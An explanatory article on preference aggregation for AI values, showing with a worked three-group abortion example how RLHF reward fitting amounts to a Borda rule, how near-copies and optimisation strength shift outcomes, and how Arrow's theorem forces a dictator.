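# Preference aggregation for setting the values of AI systems

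## What does it mean to aggregate preferences into an AI system's values?

Preference aggregation is the process of turning many people's preferences into one collective ranking or decision. Elections do this, as do committees, juries and friends choosing a restaurant. Social choice theory studies such procedures. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the Frenchmen Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda pioneered the field in the eighteenth century, and it grew rapidly in the twentieth with the work of the economist Kenneth Arrow.

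AI developers have run into the same problem. A company that trains a chatbot has to decide how it will behave towards all its users, who disagree about whether it should take sides on abortion, how blunt it should be and what it should refuse. The chatbot's "values" are the standards, built in by training, by which it favours some answers over others. The word does not imply that the chatbot has an inner life. Developers could give each user a chatbot that shares their views, and people do seem to like that. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,000 participants consistently preferred assistants that shared their opinions. But developers still need a default for the chatbot before anyone customises it. In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI conceded that no single set of behaviours is likely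 to suit everyone, but said that defaults are still powerful.

### How human judgements enter training

The main method has been reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators read a prompt with two candidate answers and mark the one they prefer. Developers then fit a reward model, a function that gives any answer a numerical score, so that preferred answers tend to score higher than rejected ones. Finally, they train the chatbot to produce answers that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. The comparisons cover only a small share of possible prompts and answers. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that the reward model therefore has to generalize to answers nobody compared, to prompts outside the collection, and from the sampled annotators to the wider public.

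Each answer gets a single score, however many people compared it. This makes sense if the annotators are all trying to judge the same fact. Condorcet proved in 1785 that if each member of a jury is independently right more often than not, the majority is more likely to be right than any single member, and its reliability approaches certainty as the jury grows. If 101 annotators are each independently right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 98% of the time. When people disagree on a question of fact, someone is mistaken, and pooling the votes mostly cancels the mistakes.

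Moral and political disagreement is different because there is no agreed truth to check the votes against. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls the two cases "noise" and "signal". Noise is unwanted variation caused by inattention, unclear guidelines or mistakes, while signal is the disagreement that arises when a task makes people draw on their own beliefs and experience.

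*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports that Zhang and colleagues found disagreement in over 30% of the examples in two public preference datasets, and attributed fewer than a quarter of those cases to pure annotation error. Most of the disagreement in these datasets is therefore not pure error, though it need not reflect moral conflict. Some of it will come from ambiguous tasks or a taste for shorter answers. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators also sometimes pick an answer without having any underlying preference, a problem that no method of combining labels can fix.

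Clear cases of value conflict are easy to find. For *CoVal*, an OpenAI project, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries what they wanted from answers to value-laden prompts. One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. The criteria with positive average ratings included leaving out moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and giving the Islamic context that helps to explain the practice. These criteria conflict because people want different things from a chatbot, not because anyone misread the instructions.

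### Answers, principles and whole models

Combining preferences requires a list of options, and for an AI system it is far from obvious what belongs on the list. People can rank single outputs, written principles, or whole policies. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) suggests that feedback should be natural for people to give, informative about their values, and usable for training, and each kind of option falls short on at least one of these criteria.

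RLHF uses people's judgments of single outputs. Comparing two concrete answers is easy, and the results can be used directly to train a reward model. Generalizing from one prompt to the next is difficult. In its 2025 exercise, OpenAI had participants rank four answers per prompt, then used the rankings and people's stated reasons to propose changes to its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. The company admitted that inferring general rules from judgments of particular conversations is imprecise, and it did not ask participants whether they agreed with the rules it had inferred.

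Asking about principles directly avoids that inference. One survey item in *DeliberationBench* (2026) states that chatbots should present trade-offs by drawing on the user's national organisations regardless of those organisations' human rights records; a competing item makes an exception for views inconsistent with fundamental rights. Principles can also shape training. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI describes the Model Spec as a target that it trains towards and evaluates against. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a language model compares answers using a written list of principles, and its judgements replace human ones. However, people can endorse the same principle and mean different things by it. Principles also still require aggregation, because someone has to combine conflicting views to write the list.

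A policy is the system's whole behaviour, meaning the probability it gives each possible answer to every possible prompt. This is what the public gets, so in one sense it is the right thing to rank. But nobody can rank neural networks by inspecting their weights, as Conitzer and colleagues note, and trying out two chatbots for an afternoon shows only a small fraction of what they will do. Considering policies does add options that a list of single answers leaves out, such as a chatbot that gives one answer to a contested question half the time and a different answer the other half.

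A person's rankings at these levels can differ. Someone might like an answer that argues her side on abortion but favour a general principle of neutrality, because she cannot know which side the chatbot would take on the next question. So a claim that a system reflects what people prefer is incomplete unless it specifies what they were comparing.

### Profiles, rules and majorities

A profile is a list of everyone's rankings of the options, whatever those options are. An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns a profile into one collective ranking, one winner or a lottery over the options. Majority voting between two options is an aggregation rule, and so is always choosing the option Alice ranks first.

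Even three people voting between two options have thousands of possible aggregation rules. Their votes can produce eight different profiles, and a rule can assign either option or a tie to each, which makes 3 to the power of 8, or 6,561, possible rules. Theorists narrow the choice by requiring rules to meet certain conditions. One of the least contentious is unanimity, or the Pareto condition, which requires that if everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.

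In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that, when there are only two options, majority rule is the only rule that works for every possible set of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and responds positively to votes. Responding positively means that a switch towards an option never hurts it, and breaks a tie in its favour. This result makes a strong case for deciding yes-or-no questions by majority vote.

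Majority rule is harder to apply when there are more than two options. The natural extension is to hold a majority vote on every pair. An option that beats all the others in these votes is called the Condorcet winner, and it has an obvious claim to be the collective choice. But there may not be one. Condorcet noticed that majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a pattern known as a majority cycle, even when every individual's own ranking is consistent.

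A ranking also doesn't show how strongly a person prefers one option to another, so a mild taste and a deep conviction look identical. Hitzig and colleagues collected both rankings and strength of preference. Participants ranked four answers, then rated criteria from -10 to 10, with the size of the number showing how much they cared. It is hard to know whether one person's 8 means the same as another's, which matters when adding such ratings up. The example that follows uses rankings alone.

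### Three groups and one contested question

Suppose somebody asks a chatbot whether abortion is wrong. It could argue for a position (option A), set out both sides (option B), or decline to discuss the matter (option C). A hundred people rank these options and fall into three groups.

| | 30 people | 45 people | 25 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | A | B | C |
| Second choice | B | C | A |
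| Third choice | C | A | B |

A sensible person could hold any of these rankings. The 30 want a straight answer, but would rather hear both sides than nothing. The 45 want to make up their own minds, and would rather the chatbot say nothing than take a stance. The 25 think a chatbot should stay out of such questions, but if it has to speak, they prefer an open stance to what they see as false balance.

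Real people voice such attitudes. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 7,434 Americans rate AI answers on 20 divisive issues. One participant praised an answer for giving a view "without trying to sugar-coat it", while another rejected a balanced answer on school vouchers because there were "not two sides of this coin". Average approval on a 0-to-1 scale was about 0.75 for answers in favor of the participant's own side, just under 0.7 for balanced answers, and just under 0.5 for answers in favor of the opposing side.

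The numbers 30, 45 and 25 are invented, though. Mishra (2023) used them in *AI Alignment and Social Choice* for three unnamed AI outputs, to show that voting rules can pick different winners. He writes that A wins under plurality voting and B wins under a majority rule with ranked ballots, but with these numbers B wins under plurality and A wins under the ranked rule.

The groups of 30 and 25 prefer A to B, so A beats B 55 to 45. The groups of 30 and 45 prefer B to C, so B beats C 75 to 25. The groups of 45 and 25 prefer C to A, so C beats A 70 to 30. This is a majority cycle, so there is no Condorcet winner. Whatever the chatbot does, there is another option that at least 55 of the 100 people prefer.

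Since pairwise majorities do not settle the matter, some further rule has to. Three familiar ones give these totals:

| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality (first choices) | 30 | 45 | 25 | B |
| Instant runoff (final round) | 55 | 45 | out | A |
| Borda (points) | 85 | 120 | 95 | B |

Plurality counts only first choices. Instant runoff eliminates the option with the fewest first choices, here C, and transfers those ballots to their next choice. The 25 people who ranked C first put A second, so A goes from 30 votes to 55 and overtakes B.

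The Borda rule scores each option by how often people prefer it to the other options. With three options, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a third place none. A gets 60 points from the 30 people who rank it first and 25 from the 25 who rank it second, for a total of 85. Counted the same way, B gets 90 + 30 = 120 and C gets 50 + 45 = 95. Adding up an option's votes in its two pairwise contests gives the same total. B, for example, gets 45 votes against A and 75 against C. The Borda rule matters here because fitting a reward model in RLHF comes close to applying it, usually without anyone having chosen it.

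C can also win, and whoever sets the order of the votes decides the winner. Suppose a committee holds two majority votes, and the winner of the first faces the remaining option in the second. If the first vote is A against B, A wins and then loses to C. If it is B against C, B wins and then loses to A. If it is C against A, C wins and then loses to B.

Everyone's preferences were the same in all of these counts, so the result depends on the rule as well as on the preferences. A developer who reports only that a chatbot follows its annotators' preferences leaves out the rule used to combine them. The result also depends on the list of options. If C is removed from the ballot, A beats B by 55 to 45 under plurality, instant runoff and Borda, although no one has changed their view of A or B. In RLHF the developer supplies that list, usually by sampling a few answers from the model.

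Mishra's profile is not an isolated case. Conitzer and colleagues give one with 23 voters and three options in which Borda, instant runoff and ranked pairs (a method that breaks a cycle by discarding the narrowest majority) produce three different winners. But the choice of rule matters less as people agree more. Had 70 of the 100 put B first, B would have won every pairwise vote and every count above, whatever the other 30 thought. In the study by Stray and colleagues, balanced answers won approval from both sides, which suggests that opinion on some of these questions may be closer to that level of agreement. However, each participant saw only one answer per issue, so we cannot tell from their ratings how they would have ranked A, B and C.

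Setting an AI system's values this way therefore raises three questions. The first is how voting rules or sums of welfare could produce those values, and which rule training already applies. The second is when a small group ends up deciding for everyone. Arrow proved that a single person must do so under any rule that meets a short list of attractive conditions. The third is whether majority rule would become dependable if people's rankings followed a pattern that made cycles like this one impossible.

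## Which voting rule is hidden in training on human comparisons?

When people disagree because they want different things, fitting a reward model to their comparisons amounts to applying a voting rule, since it combines their conflicting labels into one score. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes training losses as aggregation rules that developers apply without acknowledging them. The standard loss in RLHF is closest to the Borda count because of the model behind that loss.

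### The Bradley–Terry model

Most reward models rest on a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response y a score r(y), and assumes that the chance of someone preferring y to z depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(y beats z) = σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The function σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A response that leads by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one that leads by 2 wins 88%.

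Developers look for the scores that make the observed comparisons most probable. This is the same as minimising a total loss, to which each comparison contributes

log(1 + e^(−(r(winner) − r(loser))))

A comparison adds 0.69 to the training loss if the two responses have equal scores, 0.13 if the preferred response scores 2 higher, and 2.13 if it scores 2 lower. Minimising the total loss therefore raises the scores of preferred responses and lowers the scores of rejected ones, most strongly when the rejected response has the higher score.

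If all the labels came from one person whose judgement varied in the way the model assumes, the fitted scores would approach that person's own as the number of comparisons grew. Labels from the three groups in the example cannot fit the model because their majorities form a cycle. A would need a higher score than B, B a higher score than C, and C a higher score than A. The fitting procedure still returns three scores, so these must be some kind of compromise.

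### Why the fitted scores follow the Borda rule

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the reward model trained in RLHF ranks responses by their Borda scores. The proof assumes a single prompt with a finite list of responses, where every pair is compared equally often. It also assumes unlimited comparisons, so that the developer knows the exact share of people, p(y, z), who prefer y to z. The model must also be able to give each response any score, whatever scores the others have.

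The argument needs only a little calculus. For one pair of responses, the average loss is

−p(y, z) log σ(d) − (1 − p(y, z)) log σ(−d), where d = r(y) − r(z)

The first term covers the people who prefer y and the second covers the people who prefer z. Now differentiate with respect to r(y). The derivative of log σ(d) is 1 − σ(d), and the derivative of log σ(−d) is −σ(d), so the derivative of the whole expression is

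−p(y, z)(1 − σ(d)) + (1 − p(y, z))σ(d) = σ(d) − p(y, z)

This is the model's predicted win rate for y against z, minus the actual win rate. At the minimum of the total loss, these differences must add up to zero over all of y's opponents:

sum over z of p(y, z) = sum over z of σ(r(y) − r(z))

The left-hand side is y's Borda score, with votes expressed as shares. The fitted model therefore matches each response's total support, even where it gets pairwise comparisons wrong.

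Finally, adding ½, which is σ(0), to both sides makes the right-hand side F(r(y)), where F(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(z)) over every response z on the list, including y. F is the same function for every y. Because the sigmoid always increases, F does too, so one response has a higher Borda score than another exactly when it has a higher fitted score.

If everybody preferred y to everything else, the loss would keep falling as r(y) rose and would have no minimum. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore add a small penalty on the squares of the scores. This adds a positive multiple of r(y) to the right-hand side, which still increases with r(y), so the ordering does not change.

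For the three-group example, the Borda scores as shares are 0.85 for A, 1.20 for B and 0.95 for C. Solving the equations gives fitted scores of about −0.20, 0.27 and −0.07. The order is the same, but the predictions for individual contests are well off:

| Contest | Actual vote | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55% | 38% |
| B over C | 75% | 58% |
| C over A | 70% | 53% |

Each prediction is 17 points too low. The model cannot represent a cycle, so it spreads the error evenly around the cycle and wrongly predicts that a majority prefers B to A.

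Halpern and colleagues trace the central equation behind this result to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments. They also show that when some responses come up more often than others, the fitted scores follow a weighted Borda rule, in which beating a common opponent counts for more than beating a rare one.

Real reward models train on limited data and do not score each response independently, so they only approximate the Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the approximation on artificial data, where the options were numbers between 0 and 1. Everyone valued options below 0.8 at the number itself. Half the population valued options above 0.8 at twice the number, and the other half valued them at zero. The learned scores closely matched the Borda scores.

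They also looked at a public dataset from Anthropic, in which raters had chosen the more helpful response in half the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. They trained three reward models and tested each on pairs of answers to "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained on helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 52.4% of pairs, the model trained on harmlessness labels in 3.7%, and the model trained on both in 25.1%. The experiment shows that pooling the labels set a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness that nobody had chosen, but it doesn't prove that the pooled model was applying Borda.

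### Majority labels and the Copeland rule

When several people have compared the same pair, developers often keep the majority's choice and discard the size of the majority before fitting. According to Halpern and colleagues, the developers of many prominent systems do this because they regard the minority votes as noise.

This changes the voting rule to Copeland's, which ranks options by how many pairwise contests they win. Every p(y, z) becomes 1 or 0, and the proof is the same except that the left-hand side now counts the contests y wins. In the three-group example, each option wins one contest, so all three get the same score, and training on those scores would leave the chatbot's original mix of answers unchanged.

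The two rules can also pick different winners. Suppose the 25 people who want the chatbot to stay silent adopt the ranking of the 30 who want a stance. Now 55 people rank A, B, C and 45 rank B, C, A. A beats both B and C by 55 to 45, so it is the Condorcet winner and Copeland picks it. The Borda scores are 1.10 for A, 1.45 for B and 0.45 for C, so Borda picks B.

There is a good case for Borda's choice, since nobody ranks B last and 45 people rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favouring broad acceptability over deep support, which makes it likely to pass over polarising answers. A company that has to choose one default answer to a contested political question may want such a rule.

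Critics complain that the same tendency favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. In the altered example, more than half the population gets its second choice. This seems a reasonable compromise for civil peace on abortion, but a worse one when the prompt asks for a poem or a joke. A reward model fitted to all prompts with the same loss treats both cases the same way.

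Removing C from the list would also change the winner from B to A. All 100 people prefer B to C, which gives B 1.00 of its 1.45 points.

### Near-copies change the winner

Go back to the original three groups and suppose that the developer samples five responses, two of which are rewordings of A. People see no real difference between the three versions of A, so a choice between any two of them splits evenly. The Borda scores become:

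| | Three responses | With two near-copies of A |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 1.85 |
| B | 1.20 | 2.10 |
| C | 0.95 | 2.35 |

C now scores higher than B, though nobody's preferences have changed. Each copy of A adds 0.45 to B's score and 0.70 to C's, because 45% of people prefer B to A and 70% prefer C to A. A single copy would have tied B and C at 1.65. Adding eight near-copies of B instead would make A the winner, by 5.25 to 5.20.

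Sampling A three times as often as B or C has the same effect as adding two copies of A, so whoever supplies the candidate responses has some control over the result. Training on majority labels doesn't prevent this either. With the two copies included, C wins three pairwise contests and B wins one, so Copeland's rule also picks C.

The candidate responses in RLHF often include near-copies because a language model tends to give the same few answers in many wordings, whereas near-copies are rare among election candidates. How often each answer appears depends on the model rather than on anyone's preferences.

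In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) turned this worry into a formal requirement. If a developer adds a response very similar to an existing one, the two should get nearly the same score, and no other score should move much. They proved that the standard loss fails this requirement and proposed a reweighted loss that meets it. Each response's weight is the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response on the list, and each comparison counts in proportion to the weights of its two responses. Near-copies therefore split the weight of the region around them. If the three versions of A split the weight that A had alone, B's weighted score returns to 1.20 and C's to 0.95.

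Procaccia and colleagues tested this with the prompt "Describe Paris". OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and also played three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard loss, descriptions about romance had the highest average reward before the researchers added near-copies, and descriptions about art had the highest afterwards. With the reweighted loss, the averages hardly changed. The test shows that the problem can occur in a neural reward model, but the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't show how often the problem occurs in practice.

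The repair depends on a good measure of similarity. To build one, the developer has to represent each response as a list of numbers (an embedding), choose how to measure distance between the lists, and decide what counts as the whole space. If the embedding placed "abortion is wrong" next to "abortion is not wrong", the two answers would share a weight even though opposing groups support them. The proof assumes that people's opinions change only gradually as responses move apart, which rules this out. It also assumes many comparisons of every pair, whereas a freshly generated response often appears in only one. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar responses and comparing the groups, but the grouping would also depend on the measure of similarity.

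### Unanimous preferences can lose

When each response's score can be set independently, the Borda rule at least respects unanimity. If everyone prefers y to z, then y beats every third response at least as often as z does, and it also beats z, so its Borda score is higher. But a reward model that learned a separate score for each response could not score a response it had never seen. Real reward models instead compute scores from features of the response, using the same parameters for all responses.

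Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied the simplest version. A language model converts each response into a fixed list of features, the score is a weighted sum of the features, and training adjusts only the weights. Each rater's ranking also comes from some weighted sum of the same features, so the model could match any single rater perfectly. The loss for each comparison is a function ℓ of the loser's score minus the winner's. They proved that unanimity can fail if two conditions hold:

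- ℓ takes a value somewhere that is lower than its value when the two scores are equal.
- ℓ is either convex and never decreasing, or strictly convex.

The Bradley–Terry loss meets both conditions, as do most of the usual alternatives. For any such loss, there are features, responses and raters such that every rater prefers y to z but the fitted model scores z higher. The same theorem shows that the model can contradict a complete and consistent set of majority preferences.

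Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, give an example that makes the cause easier to see. It has one rater and three responses, and the squares of the model's two weights must add up to 1. With numbers filled in, it looks like this:

| Response | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Rater's own value | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
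| Y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

The rater gives the two features weights of 0.5 and 1, and so prefers Z to Y. The fitted weights are about 1.00 and 0.05, which put Z below Y. The rater's own weights, scaled to the permitted size, would have got all three comparisons right, but the total loss would have been 1.68 instead of 1.34. X differs greatly from the other two responses on the first feature, so a large weight there gets two comparisons right by wide margins. Y and Z are almost identical, so ranking them in the wrong order raises the loss only slightly.

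Hollender and Kraiczy compare the limit on the weights to a budget. With several raters, a limit can arise without anyone imposing it. If raters disagree about X and Y, a large gap between their scores in either direction incurs a heavy loss on the labels of the raters who ranked them the other way. This keeps the weights small, and a preference that everyone shares can then lose out to disputes that involve bigger differences in features.

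Large groups of annotators rarely agree completely, so strict violations of unanimity will be rare. But Hollender and Kraiczy point out that the "voters" can also be written principles, as in Constitutional AI. If there are only three, say helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, one response will often beat another on all three, and the reward model could still give the better response the lower score.

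A more flexible reward model does not remove the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that unanimity can also fail when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or the output of a neural network with one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded parameters. They conjecture that the result extends to deep networks like those developers use. Their counterexamples become more elaborate as the model becomes more flexible, using 4 responses for a linear model and 112 for a polynomial of degree 10. The theorems show that such failures can occur, but not how often they occur with ordinary datasets.

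Researchers have tried three kinds of repair:

- **Changing the rule.** Ge and colleagues showed that switching to majority labels isn't enough, since any linear model fitted only to the direction of each majority can violate unanimity. They designed a rule that does satisfy it. It fills the places in the ranking from the top, taking responses in Copeland order and skipping any that would make the ranking impossible for a linear model or would break a unanimous preference. The guarantee relies on every rater's ranking being linear in the features.
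- **Changing the data.** Hollender and Kraiczy proved that ordinary loss-based training of a linear model respects unanimity if the compared pairs differ in every direction equally often and by the same amount, and at least two raters have different priorities. Developers can rescale the differences to equal size fairly easily, but covering all directions evenly may require collecting more comparisons.
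- **Changing the scores.** Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, add a separate correction to each response's linear score, and compute the smallest total correction that makes the scores respect unanimity and majority preferences. When majorities form a cycle, as in the three-group example, the method has to discard at least one of them.

This last method has no corrections for new responses, so Nasipuri and colleagues also adjust its linear part to make fewer errors without them. On a dataset of real people's preferences, the adjusted linear part violated unanimity or majority preferences 16.12% less often than a linear model with the standard loss, so most of the violations remained. Nasipuri and colleagues also found a wrong value in the proof by Ge and colleagues, but say that the theorem still holds after correcting it.

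### Strong optimisation turns a small lead into near-certainty

Once the scores are fitted, developers train the chatbot on them. If this training works perfectly, the result has a simple formula, which Halpern and colleagues give:

new probability of y is proportional to (old probability of y) × e^(β r(y))

Here β measures how strongly the training favours reward over staying close to the original. Suppose the starting chatbot gives A, B and C a third of the time each, and the reward model has the fitted scores above, with B ahead of C by 0.34 and ahead of A by 0.47. The trained chatbot's answers are then:

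| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 26.7% | 42.8% | 30.5% |
| β = 10 | 0.8% | 95.9% | 3.3% |
| β = 20 | under 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

These values of β are illustrative, but the pattern follows from the exponential. Each increase in β multiplies the odds in B's favour, so if the optimisation is strong enough, any lead, however small, makes B almost certain to be chosen. Researchers call this preference collapse. Of the 100 people, 55 still prefer A to B, but the chatbot now almost always gives B. Halpern and colleagues cite studies in which stronger optimisation amplified majority views and made responses less varied.

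Collapse is sometimes desirable, since a chatbot asked for the capital of Australia shouldn't say Sydney a quarter of the time. The formula treats factual mistakes and value disagreements alike, because the reward model gives each response a single score, which doesn't show how divided people were over it. Lowering β preserves more of the disagreement, but also more of the answers that nearly everyone dislikes. Other methods, such as Nash learning, avoid the single score and can aim for a mix of answers.

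One partial remedy is to record the disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to output a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single score. They then judged each response by the bottom of its range, so that a response some raters strongly disliked would do badly. On the combined helpfulness and harmlessness data, one such model scored the harmful answer to a jailbreak prompt above the harmless one in 13.4% of cases, compared with 25.1% for the standard model, but it was two points less accurate in judging helpfulness. The method would also penalise a stance on abortion, because some raters would strongly dislike it.

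Collapse also magnifies errors made earlier in the process. With two near-copies of A among the sampled responses, C's fitted score is about 0.20 higher than B's. If β is 20 and the starting chatbot still gives each of the three answers a third of the time, the trained chatbot declines to discuss abortion about 98% of the time. Without the copies, it would set out both sides 99.9% of the time.

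## Why does Arrow's theorem hand control to a small group?

The Borda rule lets people's views of a third option affect how two others compare, and pairwise majority voting can produce a cycle. In 1950 Kenneth Arrow proved that when there are three or more options, any rule that avoids both flaws and respects unanimity must always follow one person.

### Arrow's conditions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the conditions in what is now their standard form:

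- Unrestricted domain: the rule produces a result for every possible profile.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking of all the options, perhaps with ties. It compares every pair, and it is transitive, so if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Unanimity: if everyone prefers A to B, the collective ranking puts A above B.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if everyone ranks A against B the same way in two profiles, the collective ranking of A against B is also the same in both.
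- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose preference for one option over another always becomes the collective preference, whatever others want.

By Arrow's theorem, no rule meets all five conditions when there are at least three options and a finite number of people. With two options, majority rule meets them all.

Pairwise majority voting fails only the social ordering condition, because it can produce cycles. The Borda rule always gives a ranking and respects unanimity, but it violates independence. Suppose the 45 people in the three-group example who rank B, C, A come to dislike silence and now rank B, A, C. Nobody has changed their mind about A against B, but A's Borda score rises from 85 to 130 while B's stays at 120, so A overtakes B.

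Independence concerns what happens when preferences change and the list of options stays the same. It is easily confused with removing an option from the list, and Arrow's own illustration, an election in which a candidate dies after the poll, adds to the confusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that nobody's preferences need change in that case.

### Winning once against everyone else

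*Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (Grossi, 2021) proves Arrow's theorem by tracking decisive groups. A group is decisive if the collective ranking puts one option above another whenever all the group's members do, whatever everyone else prefers. The unanimity condition makes the whole population decisive, and a dictator is a decisive group of one. The proof shows that every decisive group of two or more people contains a smaller decisive group. For simplicity, we assume that no individual ranks two options as equal, although the collective ranking may contain ties.

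The proof first shows that if a group gets its way on one pair of options when everyone else disagrees, it gets its way on every pair. Suppose a rule meets Arrow's conditions and, in one profile of rankings, puts A above B although only 30 of 100 people prefer A to B and the other 70 prefer B to A. By independence, the rule must also put A above B in every other profile where the same 30 people prefer A to B and the same 70 prefer B to A, whatever anyone thinks of C.

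Now suppose the 30 rank A above B and B above C. The other 70 all put B first and rank A and C in any order.

1. The rule puts A above B, because the 30 prefer A to B and the other 70 prefer B to A.
2. It puts B above C, because everyone prefers B to C.
3. By transitivity, it puts A above C.

This argument holds however the 70 rank A against C, so the rule puts A above C even if all 70 prefer C. By independence, this result cannot depend on where people placed B, so the rule puts A above C whenever all 30 prefer A to C.

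A similar argument works with C at the top. Let the 30 rank C, A, B, while the other 70 put A last and rank B and C as they like. Everyone prefers C to A, and the 30 get A over B, so the rule puts C above B however the 70 rank those two. Repeating the two arguments for each new pair shows that the 30 can decide any pair of the three options, in either order. If there are more than three options, any of the others can take C's place.

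If a group gets its way on one pair of options when everyone else has the opposite preference, it gets its way on every pair. Theorists call this result the "spread of decisiveness" or the "contagion lemma" (Eastaugh 2024, *Arrow's Theorem, Ultrafilters, and Reverse Mathematics*). Independence has most of its effect at this step.

### Every decisive group of two or more contains a smaller one

The second half of the proof needs a profile with a majority cycle, such as the one in the three-group example. The group of 30 ranks the options A, B, C; the group of 45 ranks them B, C, A; and the group of 25 ranks them C, A, B.

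Suppose that the 75 people who prefer B to C are a decisive group. The rule must then put B above C. It must also place A somewhere, and there are two possibilities:

- The rule puts B above A. Only the 45 prefer B to A, so they have won against the other 55. By the spreading result, the 45 are decisive on everything.
- The rule does not put B above A, so A is at least as high as B. Since B is above C, transitivity puts A above C. Only the 30 prefer A to C, so they have won against the other 70 and are decisive on everything.

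Either way, a group of 75 contains a decisive group of at most 45.

The argument works for any decisive group and any way of dividing it in two. If one part ranks the options A, B, C, the other part ranks them B, C, A, and everyone outside the group ranks them C, A, B, unrestricted domain guarantees that the rule has a result. Under either of the same two possibilities, one of the parts is decisive.

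Splitting can therefore continue until one person is left. If each split is as even as possible, it takes at most seven rounds to get from 100 people to one, and at most 33 to get from eight billion to one.

The rounds are steps in a proof, and nobody gains power as they proceed. Each one works out what the rule would do if people had certain rankings, and the dictator is the same person throughout. Arrow's theorem does not identify the dictator, because who it is depends on the rule. With two people and three options there are 13³⁶ possible rules, or about 10⁴⁰. Exactly two of them meet unanimity, independence and social ordering on the full domain. One copies the first person's ranking and the other copies the second person's.

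If individuals may rank options as equal, a dictator who is indifferent leaves the choice open. *Arrovian Juntas* (Eisermann, 2018) proves that any rule meeting the conditions other than non-dictatorship must then work down a fixed list of people. The second person decides when the first is indifferent, the third when both are, and so on.

A "dictator" in the technical sense doesn't always have power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a committee of three that decides by majority vote, where one member, Zelig, always adopts the preferences of whoever sits closest to him. Zelig is always on the winning side, so he meets the definition of a dictator even though he only follows others. This can happen because his conformity rules out many preference profiles. When the rule has to handle every profile, the dictator wins even when everybody else disagrees with him, so the word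 is closer to its ordinary meaning.

### Decisive groups and ultrafilters

Under any rule that meets Arrow's other conditions, the decisive groups form what mathematicians call an ultrafilter. An ultrafilter is a way of classifying some groups as "large" that has three properties:

- The whole population is large.
- For any group, either the group or everyone outside it is large, but never both.
- If two groups are large, the people who belong to both also form a large group.

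Unanimity gives the first property. For the second, the splitting argument shows that if we divide the whole population in two, at least one part is decisive. The two parts cannot both be decisive, because their members might have opposite preferences.

The three-group example also shows why the third property holds. Suppose the 55 people who prefer A to B are decisive, and so are the 75 who prefer B to C. The rule must put A above B and B above C, and therefore A above C. Only the 30 people in both groups prefer A to C, so they have won against everyone else and are decisive.

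The overlap between two majorities may not be a majority, as with the 30 voters shared by the 55 and the 75. Majority rule lets both groups win, and then also lets the 70 who prefer C to A win, which completes the cycle. Under Arrow's conditions, a rule can always give a consistent ranking only if the overlap between two winning groups also wins.

In a finite population, these properties imply that there is a dictator. By repeated use of the third property, the people who belong to every decisive group form a decisive group themselves, so there must be at least one of them. If there were two or more, splitting them would produce a smaller decisive group that left some of them out, which contradicts their belonging to every decisive group. So there is exactly one such person, who is the dictator.

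### Invisible dictators in infinite populations

This last argument can fail if the population is infinite, because the decisive groups can keep shrinking without ever reaching a single person. Peter Fishburn proved in 1970 that an infinite population can have a rule that meets all five of Arrow's conditions. In 1972 Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann explained how by proving that the decisive groups form an ultrafilter whatever the size of the population, and that the rule has a dictator exactly when a single person forms a decisive group.

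Economists sometimes treat a very large population as continuous, like the points on a line, so that any one person's share of the total is zero. If such a population is divided into 1,000 slices of 0.1% each, one of the slices must be decisive, because the whole population is decisive and splitting a decisive group into any finite number of parts leaves at least one decisive part. With a million slices, the decisive group contains one millionth of the people. Kirman and Sondermann showed that for any positive share, however small, there is a decisive group smaller than that. They described such rules as having "invisible dictators", since the decisive groups shrink towards a point that corresponds to no actual person.

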